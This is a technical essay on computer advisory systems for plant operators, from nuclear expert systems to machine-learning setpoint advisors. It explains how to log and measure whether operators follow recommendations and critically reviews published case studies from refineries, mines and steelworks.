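The work at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory began with *REACTOR*, an expert system for diagnosing and treating reactor accidents. It combined an event-oriented strategy, which identifies the accident and then responds to it, with a function-oriented strategy, which restores safety functions such as cooling even if the cause is still unknown. The function-oriented strategy used a response tree to represent the ways to provide a safety function with the equipment that still works.

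William Nelson and Harold Blackman worked on the resulting Response Tree System, which assessed the reactor's state and recommended corrective actions. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* describes colour displays, a touch panel and a simulated reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for the tests.

In the first experiment, in 1983, 28 reactor operators had to line up a piping system to inject coolant and stop a rise in temperature. The task was difficult because components or their supporting systems could fail. *Response tree evaluation* reports that operators performed no better with the aid than without it. An experiment with 28 people could easily miss a small benefit, but the result is still a warning because the aid was built for this task.

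The team then automated the response tree and tested it with trained reactor operators in a second controlled experiment, described in a second report, *Response tree evaluation*. Blackman and Nelson (1988) later used the Idaho experiments in *Unexpected effects of computer presented procedures* to discuss pitfalls in having a computer present or select an operator's procedures.

A sound aid may not help if operators already know what to do, or if they lose as much time reading and checking the advice as it saves. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* describes two further risks: operators may be underloaded if they only have to follow advice, or overloaded if they have to understand and check an additional system.

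Diagnostic aids did better. In 1991, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested a rule-based system called DISKET on a full-scale simulator of a pressurized water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that operators made better diagnoses with DISKET. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* describes an aid that quickly suggested which procedures were likely to apply. This aid made faults easier to diagnose and reduced errors.

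These results suggest that it is easier to help operators work out what is wrong than to help them carry out the response. They don't prove it, because the experiments used different software, simulators and tasks, and no one gave the same operators both kinds of aid in the same accident.

The display can also change what operators notice. *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance* reports an experiment that supported directing operators' attention to where it was needed most. But this worsened performance in less critical but still important cases, where operators did better when they could choose where to look. If a display puts one urgent diagnosis in the middle of the screen, the other warnings should therefore remain easy to find.

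### Who directs the inquiry

The role an aid gives its user matters as much as what it advises on. In 1987, Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods published a study of technicians who used an expert system to troubleshoot electromechanical equipment. The system's designers had expected the technician to gather data for it, making each measurement it requested and entering the result until it gave a diagnosis.

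Diagnosis with the software often went wrong because it could not handle some situations, some of its instructions were incomplete, and a mistaken entry could lead it away from the real fault. Technicians who simply supplied data and followed instructions had trouble recovering. Those who directed the inquiry did better, because they had their own idea of the fault, questioned tests that made no sense, and redirected the software when its diagnosis went wrong.

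The task was equipment troubleshooting, with no running process to control, so the finding may not transfer fully to plant operators. An on-line system also reads most of its data from sensors instead of asking the user for it. But an operator can still become just as passive by approving whatever the software recommends. In systems whose operators routinely approved the advice, Stanley wrote, "the human acts as a random deadtime in the loop". Deadtime is the delay before a control action has any effect. An operator who adds only this delay slows the system down without making it safer.

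A better design gives the operator something to investigate. EPAK's simulation let operators test their own proposals, and BNFL's ranked list showed them more than one explanation. The operator should also be able to enter facts that no sensor measures, such as a pump being out for repair, and see whether the advice changes.

### Diagnosis, procedures or economic setpoints

Operators can improve on fallible advice only if they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. In an invented example, an aid is right in 70 cases out of 100, and an operator working alone would be right in 60. Accepting all the advice gives 70 correct decisions. An operator who can check the advice well might accept 95% of the good recommendations and 30% of the bad ones. If that operator is right in 60% of the cases where they reject the advice, the total rises to about 81. With the same success rate after rejections,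 an operator who can't tell the difference and accepts 80% of both gets only 68, fewer than by accepting everything. The example shows why advice that operators can check deserves priority.

The three main kinds of advice differ a lot in this respect. The entries below are judgements based on the examples above and may not hold for a particular plant.

| Advice | How quickly can the operator check it? | How soon does the result show? | What does an error cost? |
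|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, such as a stuck valve | Seconds on the screen, or minutes if someone has to go and look | Minutes, after an inspection | Usually a wasted trip, but more if it distracts from the real fault |
| Procedure, such as a way to restore cooling | Seconds for most steps, but longer for whether it is the right procedure | Usually minutes | Little in routine work, but possibly severe in an emergency |
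| Economic setpoint, such as a lower tray temperature | Seconds for the limits, but the saving is hard to check | Hours for the process, and often weeks for the money | Usually a small loss, but a whole tank of product near a quality limit |

Fault diagnosis is usually the best task to start with. The advice should cover faults that operators tend to miss, that they can easily confirm, and that happen often enough for them to learn how reliable the advice is. Sticking valves and drifting sensors meet all three conditions in many plants. A fault that happens once in ten years is too rare for operators to learn this on the job, however serious it is, so they would have to practise with the advice on a simulator. The engineers should also record every false alarm from the first day, because a high detection rate means little to an operator who has had dozens of false alarms that month.

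Advice on procedures needs more caution. The software can safely find a document, keep the operator's place in it and display the relevant readings. Choosing the procedure is riskier, because if the choice is wrong, the operator can follow every later step correctly and still make the wrong response. The Idaho result is a good reason to test such an aid with the plant's own operators, including on cases where its advice is wrong, before relying on it. Operators should also have an independent way to confirm that an irreversible step is needed.

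Advice on economic setpoints is the hardest to check, but it may also be worth the most, because a tray temperature that is 2 °C too high wastes steam every hour, whereas a valve sticks only occasionally. Predicting something the operator will see during the same shift makes this advice easier to judge. For the methanol column, the display could show that lowering the temperature from 92 °C to 90 °C should save 0.3 tonnes of steam an hour and raise the methanol in the water from 0.02% to 0.05%, both within two hours. If the methanol rises to 0.2% instead, the operator has a clear reason to return to 92 °C. A correct prediction supports the process model but doesn't prove that the move was profitable, because the steam price in the optimizer may still be wrong.

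The same questions apply to newer advisory systems, including furnace guidance systems and language-model assistants. A well-written explanation helps only if it points to something the operator can verify.

A company that mainly wants economic advice for a plant may still need diagnosis first. Stanley lists checking sensors and models for plant optimization among the reasons companies bought expert systems. If the analyser on the methanol column is reading low, the optimizer will overestimate the margin below the purity limit and may recommend a temperature that puts the water off specification. The system should instead withhold the new setpoint and prompt the operator to have the analyser checked.

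## Measuring whether operators follow the advice

A plant can rarely tell afterwards from production data alone whether operators acted on the advice. To measure this, the plant has to log recommendations from the first day, decide in advance what counts as following one, and find out what operators would have done without the advice.

### What to log

The advisor should write a record every time it calculates a recommendation, including the ones it doesn't display. Suppose it advises lowering the tray temperature on the methanol column from 92 °C to 90 °C. A complete record, with invented entries, could look like this:

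| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and episode | No. 418, the first in episode 97 |
| Time and status | 10:00, displayed |
| Setting before, and setting advised | 92 °C, 90 °C |
| Seen | Operator opened the advice at 10:12 |
| Answer and reason | Accepted in part, "feed tank changes at 11:00" |
| Later settings | 91 °C at 10:20, 90 °C at 11:30, 92 °C at 14:00 |
| Circumstances | Crew B, day shift, controller in automatic, model version 3 |

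The later settings must come from the control system's history, because an operator who presses "accept" may have to deal with an alarm before changing anything. Hospitals have the same problem. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors signed only 33% of the orders they placed in the alert to start an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug, and 12% of the orders to change the dose of such a drug.

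Much of this information is easy to get. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress*, an article from an automation supplier, describes a benchmarking method that counts setpoint changes per operator per day and repeated interventions. Some advisory products also record some of it. Augury's *Tracking set points and how they impact performance*, a software manual, describes a screen that lists each published recommendation with the operator's action.

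It is harder to tell whether the operator saw the advice. In the simulated control room of *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants who agreed with a suggestion had to acknowledge it before acting. But if only agreement needs a click, an operator who rejects the advice leaves the same record as one who never looked. A "no" button with a short list of reasons would distinguish the two cases. Unseen recommendations should still count as not followed, since unread advice has also failed, but the plant should also report them separately.

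### Three measures, fixed in advance

The follow rate needs a tolerance and a time window:

follow rate = displayed recommendations that the setting matches within the window ÷ all displayed recommendations

The tolerance has to be well below the smallest move the system recommends. With a tolerance of 1 °C and advice to move by 1 °C, an operator who does nothing counts as following it. On the methanol column, 0.2 °C would be reasonable. The window should give the operator time to finish other work, but it shouldn't outlast the advice. A longer window also picks up more moves that operators make for unrelated reasons.

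In the record above, the setting reached 90 °C at 11:30, so the advice counts as followed with a two-hour window but as ignored with a one-hour window. Anyone who chooses the window after seeing the data can therefore choose the result, so the plant should write both numbers down before the trial.

A yes-or-no measure misses partial moves, so the plant also needs

fraction of the move made = (later setting − setting before) ÷ (advised setting − setting before)

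At 11:00 the column was at 91 °C, so the fraction was (91 − 92) ÷ (90 − 92) = 0.5. A value of 1 means the full advised move, and a negative value means a move in the opposite direction. Reporting the distribution of these fractions is better than averaging them, because an operator who goes twice as far as advised and another who does nothing average to 1, as if both had followed the advice exactly.

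Neither measure detects a setting that the next person puts back. For that the plant can use

time at the advised setting = time within tolerance ÷ time for which the advice remained valid

If 90 °C remained the best temperature from 10:00 until 18:00, the column ran at the best temperature for two and a half of those eight hours, or 31% of the time.

These measures suit numerical advice. For a ranked list, such as BNFL's list of possible faults, the rank of the option the operator chose is more useful. FabTime, a supplier to chip factories, measures how far down the dispatch list operators go to pick the next batch. The company knew of no published benchmark for good performance.

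### Repeated advice and the choice of denominator

Suppose the optimizer displays the same advice, 90 °C, twelve times in a day while both shifts stay at 92 °C. It also displays three other recommendations once each, and operators adopt all three. Counting every display gives a follow rate of 3 in 15, or 20%. If all twelve repeats count as one episode, the rate is 3 in 4, or 75%. But each shift made its own decision, so the fairest count is two refusals and three acceptances, or 60%. An episode should therefore end when the setting matches the advice, when the advice changes by more than the tolerance, or when the shift ends.

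Published figures vary just as much with the denominator. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* evaluated 106 alerts that suggested a beta-blocker (a heart drug) for 61 patients. Clinicians "adopted" 62% of the alerts, meaning only that they didn't dismiss them outright. They prescribed the drug after 14% of the alerts, or for 25% of the patients.

Some adoption measures use a denominator that leaves out most refusals. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) describes a system that recommends transfers, which operators accept or replace with their own. The paper defines adoption as the accepted amount divided by the total amount operators transferred. If the system recommended ten equal transfers and operators accepted two, cancelled eight and added none of their own, adoption would be 100%. Mean daily adoption was 23.92% before deployment and 73.93% afterwards, but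 these figures don't show how many recommendations operators accepted.

A rejection rate can also be based on too few cases. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) gives an operator-rejection rate of 23% at one polymer facility, from six months in which the team evaluated 15 policies. Three rejections out of 15 would be 20% and four would be 27%, so the 23% can't simply be the share of those policies that operators rejected. Even if it were about three in 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 45%.

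*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) avoided counting existing agreement as influence. Participants predicted a risk before seeing the algorithm's prediction, and the acceptance rate included only cases where the two differed. Plant operators rarely write down what they intend to do, so a plant needs another way to find out.

### Comparing displayed advice with hidden advice

The best way to measure whether operators follow the advice is to run some recommendations in shadow mode, where operators can't see them, and score them by the same rules as the displayed ones. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls this silent deployment. The attributable follow rate is the share of displayed recommendations scored as followed minus the share of hidden ones scored as followed.

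In an invented trial, the column's settings match 130 of 200 displayed recommendations (65%) and 40 of 100 hidden ones (40%). The attributable follow rate is 65 − 40 = 25 percentage points. About 80 of the 130 matches (40% of 200) would have happened anyway, and the display accounts for the other 50.

The 95% confidence interval, in percentage points, is

25 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) = 25 ± 12

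or roughly 13 to 37 points. This formula treats the 300 recommendations as independent, which they aren't, because one cautious operator may refuse everything on a shift. With five recommendations per shift and a correlation of 0.2 between answers on the same shift, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. The interval then widens to about 9 to 41 points. The advice still has a clear effect, but the plant knows its size only roughly.

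The 25 points also understate how persuasive the advice was, because operators would have made 40% of the moves anyway. If the display never deters them from those moves, it changed their behaviour in 25 of the other 60 cases in every 100, or 42%. Wang and Baiocchi propose separate measures for cases like these, in which a person would have disagreed with the algorithm without seeing its advice but complies after seeing it.

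### Randomizing the display

Engineers should choose at random when to display the advice. If they display it only when the plant is calm, operators will have more time to follow it, and the measured effect of the display will include the effect of the calm conditions. A before-and-after comparison has a similar weakness, because the feed, the season or the crew may change at the same time as the display.

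Randomizing each recommendation separately works badly on a process with lasting effects. If an operator accepts 90 °C at 10:00, there is nothing left to test at noon. If the operator instead reads the advice at 10:00 and acts on it at 12:15, after the software has hidden it, the match wrongly counts toward the group without advice. Randomizing whole shifts avoids most of these problems. For the trial above, the plant could take three shifts of the same type worked by the same crew and draw lots for the one without advice. Twenty such groups would give 60 shifts and, at five recommendations per shift, the 300 in the example. Hiding advice in a third of the shifts instead of half reduces precision only slightly, since an equal split would narrow the interval from 12 points either side to 11.

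Keeping the crew constant matters. *Comparison of operator performance in a mineral processing plant* found statistically significant differences between operators in most of the process variables. Feed also varies, and Vizcarra and Napier-Munn warn in *Experimental Design for Continuous Improvement and Optimisation* that day-to-day variation often obscures the effect of a plant trial. Comparing neighbouring periods removes some of this variation. If the plant also compares production between those periods, it can use the test in Napier-Munn and Meyer's *A modified paired t-test for the analysis of plant trials* (1999), which accounts for the similarity between successive days and needs fewer trials than the standard test.

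The first hours of each shift are still a problem, because the column may still be running at a setting that the previous crew adopted. The simplest remedy is to score only recommendations that first appear after a fixed settling period. Engineers also have to keep the hidden advice out of morning meetings and shift notes. They should never hide safety advice for a trial.

Alternating shifts can't remove habits that build up over weeks. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing each decision gives a biased answer if repeated exposure changes how people respond. In one of their models, agreement with displayed advice grows with the share of recent advice that a person has seen:

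chance of a match = baseline + immediate effect + (habit effect × share of recent advice displayed)

With a baseline of 40%, an immediate effect of 15 points and a habit effect of 10, operators who always see the advice settle at a 65% follow rate. Those who see half of it settle at 60%, so the trial would find an attributable follow rate of 20 points when permanent display would produce 25. The trial could also overestimate the effect of permanent display, because hiding some advice may make operators more likely to follow the rest. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, people who received advice less often tended to follow it more, with a correlation of −0.23 between frequency and acceptance.

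Wang and Baiocchi's solution is a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people always receive advice, some never do, some start partway through and others stop partway through. Even its basic form needs at least two decision-makers per time period. People who share a control room see the same screens, so the crew counts as one decision-maker, and a plant with five crews could manage only two periods. Small groups of workers are common in factories. For example, the Siemens plant in Zug used for the manufacturing experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) had at most 56 workers available in a shift, and 48 were included in the analysis. Most plants will have to alternate shifts with and without advice and accept that the result applies to intermittent advice.

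### Finding selective adoption

A follow rate of 65% could mean that operators follow about two-thirds of every kind of advice, or nearly all of one kind and little of another. The table breaks down the results of the same invented trial in four ways.

| Recommendations | Displayed, matched | Hidden, matched | Attributable follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray temperature | 66 of 120 (55%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 20 points |
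| Reflux flow | 64 of 80 (80%) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 33 points |
| Towards purer product | 90 of 100 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 points |
| Towards the purity limit | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 points |
| Day shift | 75 of 100 (75%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 35 points |
| Night shift | 55 of 100 (55%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 points |
| Small moves | 112 of 140 (80%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 30 points |
| Large moves | 18 of 60 (30%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 13 points |

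Operators accept nearly all the advice to make the product purer and refuse most of the advice to run closer to the limit. But they usually move towards purer product even when the recommendation is hidden, so displaying it raises the follow rate by only 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for advice to run closer to the limit. A manager who looked only at follow rates might remove the advice to run closer to the limit, although it may be changing more decisions.

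The subgroups are small, however. The 10-point gap between 20% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points, even before allowing for differences between shifts, so chance could easily explain it. The gap between 90% and 40% is far too large to be explained by chance. A plant should choose a few comparisons before the trial and treat any others as leads to follow up. For large moves, it should also check what fraction of the recommended move operators made, because those who regularly make half the move are not ignoring the advice.

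### Controlled field studies

No published trial in a process plant appears to have compared showing operators setpoint advice with hiding it. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 149 were medical and only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from medicine.

Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, come closest to the comparison above. They randomized 5,060 hospital patients with acute kidney injury, all taking drugs that might harm the kidneys. For half the patients, software alerted the doctors and suggested stopping the drug. Within 24 hours, doctors stopped at least one such drug for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. The attributable rate was 5.2 points, with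 an interval of roughly 2.5 to 8.

| Drug | Stopped with an alert | Stopped without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% | 3 points |
| Blood-pressure drugs (RAAS inhibitors) | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| Acid reducers (proton pump inhibitors) | 22% | 17% | 5 points |

The painkiller alerts had the highest follow rate but made the least difference, too little to rule out chance, because doctors were already stopping those drugs. The same doctors could treat patients in both groups, so they might have applied what they learned from the alerts to patients in the group without them. Wilson and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that the effect shrank as doctors saw more alerts.

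Two trials of the Beacon Caresystem, which advises on ventilator settings in intensive care, resemble process control more closely. The system fits a physiological model to the patient and calculates better settings, which a clinician then enters. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a … decision support system*, Patel, Mumby and colleagues (2024) randomized 95 patients in three countries to have the advice switched on or off. Using a two-hour window, they found that for the median patient, clinicians followed 66% of the advice on oxygen and the related baseline pressure, but only 44% of the advice on pressure support, which assists the patient's own breaths.

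Patel and colleagues give follow rates only for patients whose clinicians saw the advice, so we can't calculate an attributable rate. They do report that clinicians made a median of 2.31 changes a day to breathing rate with advice and 0.94 without it. For oxygen, the medians were 8.27 and 7.50, a difference that chance could explain. Clinicians may already have been making many of the oxygen changes, but we can't tell from the counts whether those changes matched the advice.

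The other trial, *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* (Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues, 2024), analysed 112 patients and found a much higher follow rate. Clinicians followed the advice on 88% of occasions within two hours, made no change on 9%, and moved at least one setting the opposite way on 3%. They also changed the oxygen setting 9.6 times a day, compared with 4.5 without advice. Patel and colleagues ran their trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they think contributed to the ignored advice. The rates were also calculated differently, since 88% is a share of all occasions and the lower figures are medians across patients. A follow rate from one site is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another, even with the same product.

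In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied Alibaba Group warehouses, where packers departed from the algorithm's instructions on 5.8% of packages. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned each order to the original algorithm or to one that anticipated these departures. On the packages that the new algorithm targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the original algorithm. Both groups received instructions, so the experiment can't show what packers would do without them.

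In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested advice on which drinks to stock in vending machines. On average, workers were reluctant to follow it, but they were more willing once the algorithm included their own forecasts. The workers had an incentive to increase sales, according to a summary by HKUST (2022), so a shared goal was not enough to make them comply.

Simulated plants offer the nearest comparison in process control. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested four groups of 23 participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with different levels of support. One group had no support and another had an AI advisor. Most participants were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. They had fewer habits to change than operators who have run the same unit for years.

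## What machine-learning setpoint advisors have achieved

Companies that use machine-learning advisors often report higher output, lower costs or accurate predictions, but they rarely report how often operators followed the advice. That rate cannot be inferred from the other results, because a model can predict accurately even if operators ignore it, and output can rise for reasons unrelated to the advice.

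### How an advisor learns from plant history

The simplest kind of advisor recommends settings from the plant's own best past results. The one in *An IIoT machine model for achieving consistency in product quality* (2021) finds past records that match the machine's present state, picks the one with the highest quality score, and recommends its range of settings. On the methanol column, an advisor like this might find 40 past hours with the same feed and recommend the tray temperature from the cheapest hour. If that hour looked cheap only because the steam meter was reading low, the advice will be wrong.

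Most advisors fit a regression model to the history instead. The model predicts the result of any combination of settings, including combinations the plant has never run, and an optimizer searches for the combination with the best prediction. But this search also tends to favor combinations whose results the model overestimates. Suppose ten settings would all give the same output, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4%. On average, the highest of the ten predictions will be about 6% too high, so the advisor would predict a 6% gain that the plant would not get.

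Prediction errors are usually largest where the plant has seldom run, so engineers keep the optimizer's search close to past operation. *Prediction and operational efficiency for system-wide optimization of an industrial processing system* (2024), a patent, gives an example in which the model predicts 122 gallons of throughput in region A and 120 in region B. The optimizer should choose B because the model has far more data there and is more accurate.

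The patented method does this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. An autoencoder trained on the plant's history reconstructs familiar combinations well and strange ones badly. The optimizer then maximizes

predicted output − λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reconstruction error were 5 in region A and 1 in region B (invented values), λ = 1 would give scores of 117 and 119, so B wins. With λ = 0.25, A would win by 120.75 to 119.75. The engineers who choose λ are therefore deciding how far the advisor may depart from habit.

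Keeping setpoints within ordinary operating limits may not be enough to ensure that a model's predictions are reliable. In the refinery model of *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (2026), every solution optimized under a carbon dioxide limit stayed within the permitted domain but exceeded the threshold for the model's fuel-oil residual score. The threshold was only 11.92 grams a second, in a refinery making roughly 45 kilograms of fuel oil a second. Exceeding it is a reason to doubt the model's predictions at those settings, but doesn't prove that the settings were bad.

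If operators have never run the column below 91 °C, an advisor that stays close to past operation is unlikely to recommend 90 °C, even if 90 °C is better. It will mostly bring the average shift closer to the best shifts. To find better settings than the best shifts used, the plant has to make small, deliberate changes and add the results to the data, as Hennepin's operators did with Ultramax.

### Suncor's oil-sands advisor

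Suncor Energy, a Canadian oil-sands company, has used a site-wide advisor since January 2019. *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* (2022) estimates its value at tens of millions of dollars a year. The abstract doesn't explain how this estimate was calculated or give a figure for operator uptake.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, give a more technical account in *Regression Optimization for System-level Production Control* (2021). They don't name the company, but it is a major Canadian oil-sands producer whose system started in the same month, so this is almost certainly the same advisor.

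The site mines ore and extracts bitumen, a very heavy oil, in two parallel plants. A third plant processes the diluted bitumen further, and two upgraders turn it into different grades of synthetic crude oil. Tanks between the stages let one plant keep running for a while when another stops. The advisor recommends settings such as the tonnage of ore from the mine and the feed rates of the upgraders.

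Phan and colleagues had three years of data from more than 100,000 tags, which are individual measurements or calculated values. Most tags were recorded every five minutes, but laboratory results came only every 12 hours. They fitted a separate model to each plant and let software choose among four kinds. Decision trees, which divide the data into regions and fit a straight-line relationship in each, worked best for the first three plants. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which join straight-line pieces end to end, worked best for the upgraders.

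The optimizer maximizes the synthetic crude leaving the upgraders, subject to three sorts of constraint:

- output of each plant = learned function of its inflow and setpoints
- output of the third plant = flow to upgrader 1 + flow to upgrader 2 + amount held in the tank
- every setpoint, flow and tank level stays within its limits

Because the models consist of straight-line pieces, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers can solve to a guaranteed optimum. Each region of a decision tree gets a variable that is 1 if the plant is operating in that region and 0 otherwise, and these variables must sum to 1. In 200 runs from different starting points, the solver found the optimum every time, in about 0.1 seconds. A conventional method took around 7 seconds and found it in 87% of runs with MARS models and 65% with trees. In 26 of the 200 MARS runs, the conventional method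 ended more than 3% short of the optimum.

That is the model's optimum, and the real plant's may differ. The models' errors on test data were 4% to 8%. Phan and colleagues compared the advisor's recommendations with what a human expert did over one month, under similar constraints, maintenance schedules and ore supply, and found an improvement of about 1.9% in synthetic crude production. They don't report whether operators applied the recommendations that month, or whether the extra production was measured or predicted. If the model predicted it, the gain is smaller than the model's error, and some of it could come from the search favouring settings where the model overestimates production.

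A gain of 1.9% could plausibly be worth tens of millions of dollars. A hypothetical site making 300,000 barrels a day would gain 5,700 barrels a day, worth about $21 million a year at a margin of $10 a barrel. This assumes the site gets the full gain every day, and neither paper shows that Suncor's team made the estimate this way.

Partial uptake could be especially harmful to the results of a site-wide advisor, because its recommendations depend on each other. If the mine sends 2% more ore but the upgrader's operators keep their old feed rate, the extra bitumen fills a tank and the mine then has to slow down again. The mine's follow rate would be 100%, but the site would produce no extra crude. Daily Oil Bulletin's *Energizing The Oil And Gas Industry With AI*, an article sponsored by IBM, describes what may be the same project, covering 35 plants in 12 business units with more than 100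 models. At that size, many people have to agree before a site-wide plan takes effect, so a useful follow rate would count complete plans carried out as well as individual settings. The article gives neither number.

### Oil wells, mines and chemical plants

At Chevron's Kaybob Duvernay gas field in Alberta, engineers had to review and approve every recommendation from a system that advised on wells and compressors. JPT's *Field Deployments of AI-Based IOCaaS Advancing Artificial Lift and Flow Assurance* doesn't give the approval rate. Two executives of OPX Ai, the system's supplier, wrote the article. They report that operating expenses fell by 5% in the first year and that output was about 6% higher than projected, after allowing for new wells. They credit the system with only part of the extra output.

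The projection matters because output from these wells falls every year, and a pessimistic forecast makes any system look good. ConocoPhillips, which used the same product at another Canadian field, calculated an increase of 3% to 4% over its forecast after four months and expected about 6% later. By the end of Chevron's deployment year, the software could change some valve setpoints and restart compressors without approval. The executives say this happened as the models proved accurate, but they don't say what approval rate or accuracy Chevron required first.

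*Machine Learning and the Internet of Things Enable Steam Flood Optimization* (2019) describes an advisor that recommends how to divide injected steam among oil wells. The 3% increase in production it reports is the model's forecast for its own plan, not a measured gain.

The best-known example in mining is the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, where a model recommended feeding the grinding mill faster than its operators thought it could run. According to McKinsey's *Inside a mining company's AI transformation*, they tried it, the mill was still steady after 12 hours, and it kept up the faster pace for weeks. The site's general manager then expected more of the model's recommendations to produce results. McKinsey sells this kind of work and doesn't say how many recommendations operators carried out.

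McKinsey's *AI* makes broader claims, including a 10% to 15% increase in production at processing plants that applied AI. Companies that chose to adopt AI reported these gains, and McKinsey describes no comparison with similar plants that didn't. One of its examples is a copper mine whose operators recognized three types of ore and rarely changed their settings. Machine learning found seven types, and new settings for each raised production by more than 10% in under six months. Much of that gain may have come from the new classification, which the mine could have used without a live advisor.

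Some mines measure whether operators follow recommendations. An engineer's own project page, *Mining Process Optimization Platform*, describes a system that makes recommendations every four hours and has a dashboard for monitoring adherence to them. The published results are "throughput uplift scenarios" of more than 100 tonnes an hour and unspecified improvements in copper recovery. They don't include adherence figures, which would have been more informative.

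The chemicals producer Albemarle has recorded more than $150 million in annual savings from AI and analytics, one of its managers says in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*. The figure is more credible than a supplier's claim because it comes from a plant owner. But it covers thousands of models that predict equipment failures, quality problems and production losses, with no separate figure for setpoint advice or for how often operators followed it. The polymer facility with a 23% operator-rejection rate is one of the few plants with any published rate, and it is unclear what the 23% is a percentage of. Follow rates from cement works and water-treatment plants are equally hard to find.

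### Blast-furnace guidance

A blast furnace turns iron ore into molten iron, known as hot metal. Steelmakers have used computer guidance on blast furnaces for decades, so they are a good place to look for records of operator agreement. Hashimoto and Masuda, who work for the Japanese steelmaker JFE, and their colleagues explain in *A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation* (2026) why people still run most of the process. A typical furnace is 40 metres high and makes about 10,000 tonnes of hot metal a day, and nobody can measure its internal state directly. If the metal cools and solidifies inside, recovery takes more than a month.

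Changes also take effect slowly. Injecting more powdered coal raises the temperature of the hot metal only after about three hours, and adding more coke at the top takes six to eight. An operator who follows good advice may see the temperature keep falling for most of the shift and be tempted to add more coal. A plant that measures the follow rate should therefore give the operator a short window to make the change, then check whether anyone reversed it before it could take effect.

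Kobe Steel's system, AI Souro, predicts the hot-metal temperature five hours ahead. In *Process Control Supporting Ever-changing Manufacturing*, Maeda, Eguchi and colleagues describe a single case in which it predicted a sudden drop. The operator raised the temperature of the air blown into the furnace, and the hot metal stayed within its range. They all work for Kobe Steel, so this is the plant owner's own account, and they don't report how many warnings the system gave or how many of them operators acted on.

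They also treat the outcome as validation of the model, which overstates the evidence. If the temperature stays in range after the operator acts, we can't tell whether the action prevented a drop or no drop was coming. Since the model takes operators' actions as an input, Kobe Steel could rerun it with the hotter air included and compare that prediction with the measured temperature. It could also test the original predictions on occasions when nobody intervened.

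Kobe Steel did count operators' actions in a different process. At a waste incinerator, software predicted rises in carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides and adjusted the air flow automatically. In September 2016, operators made no manual interventions for carbon monoxide and about half as many for nitrogen oxides as in September 2015. Carbon monoxide concentrations fell by 11.5% and nitrogen oxide concentrations by 27.5%. Because this was closed-loop control, the count measures how often operators had to step in rather than how often they followed advice. The waste may also have differed between the two months. Still, a similar count would be easy to make for the blast furnace.

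Other reports describe results without saying who made the changes. According to *Application of AI techniques to blast furnace operations*, Kawasaki Steel combined expert-system guidance with automatic setting of the air temperature at its Mizushima works. In a system like that, the log has to separate the operator's changes from the software's, or automatic changes will inflate the follow rate. *A novel intelligent optimization and guidance method for blast furnace* reports industrial trials that kept the difference between theoretical and actual yield within 30 tonnes and cut the rate of iron loss by up to 17.65%, but it gives no rate of agreement. *Predictive control of blast furnace temperature in steelmaking* (2025) reports an optimizer that held the temperature within about 7.6 °C of its target, but this too is evidence about the models and doesn't show that operators used them.

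Hashimoto and colleagues designed an interface that lets operators test a possible change, such as less coke or more air, before deciding what to do. A physical model predicts how the change will affect temperature, production, pressure and carbon use. Because the interface makes no recommendations, a follow rate would make little sense as a measure of its performance. A plant could instead record which options operators tried, which one they chose, and whether the furnace responded as the model predicted.

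### The Port Arthur pilot

TotalEnergies began testing Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant in October 2024 at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The pilot covered the delayed coker, which heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Thomas Klein, a process control professional at the refinery, presented the results at a Honeywell user conference, and Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reported them.

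The first task was to predict dips in steam pressure, which can trip a compressor and force the refinery to burn off gas in its flare. The assistant predicted the dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, which gives operators time to decide which less important equipment should lose its steam. Accuracy "increased by 85%", but this means little without the starting accuracy. Even an accuracy of 85% could be poor for a rare event. If pressure dips in one hour out of 20, a model that never predicts a dip is right 95% of the time.

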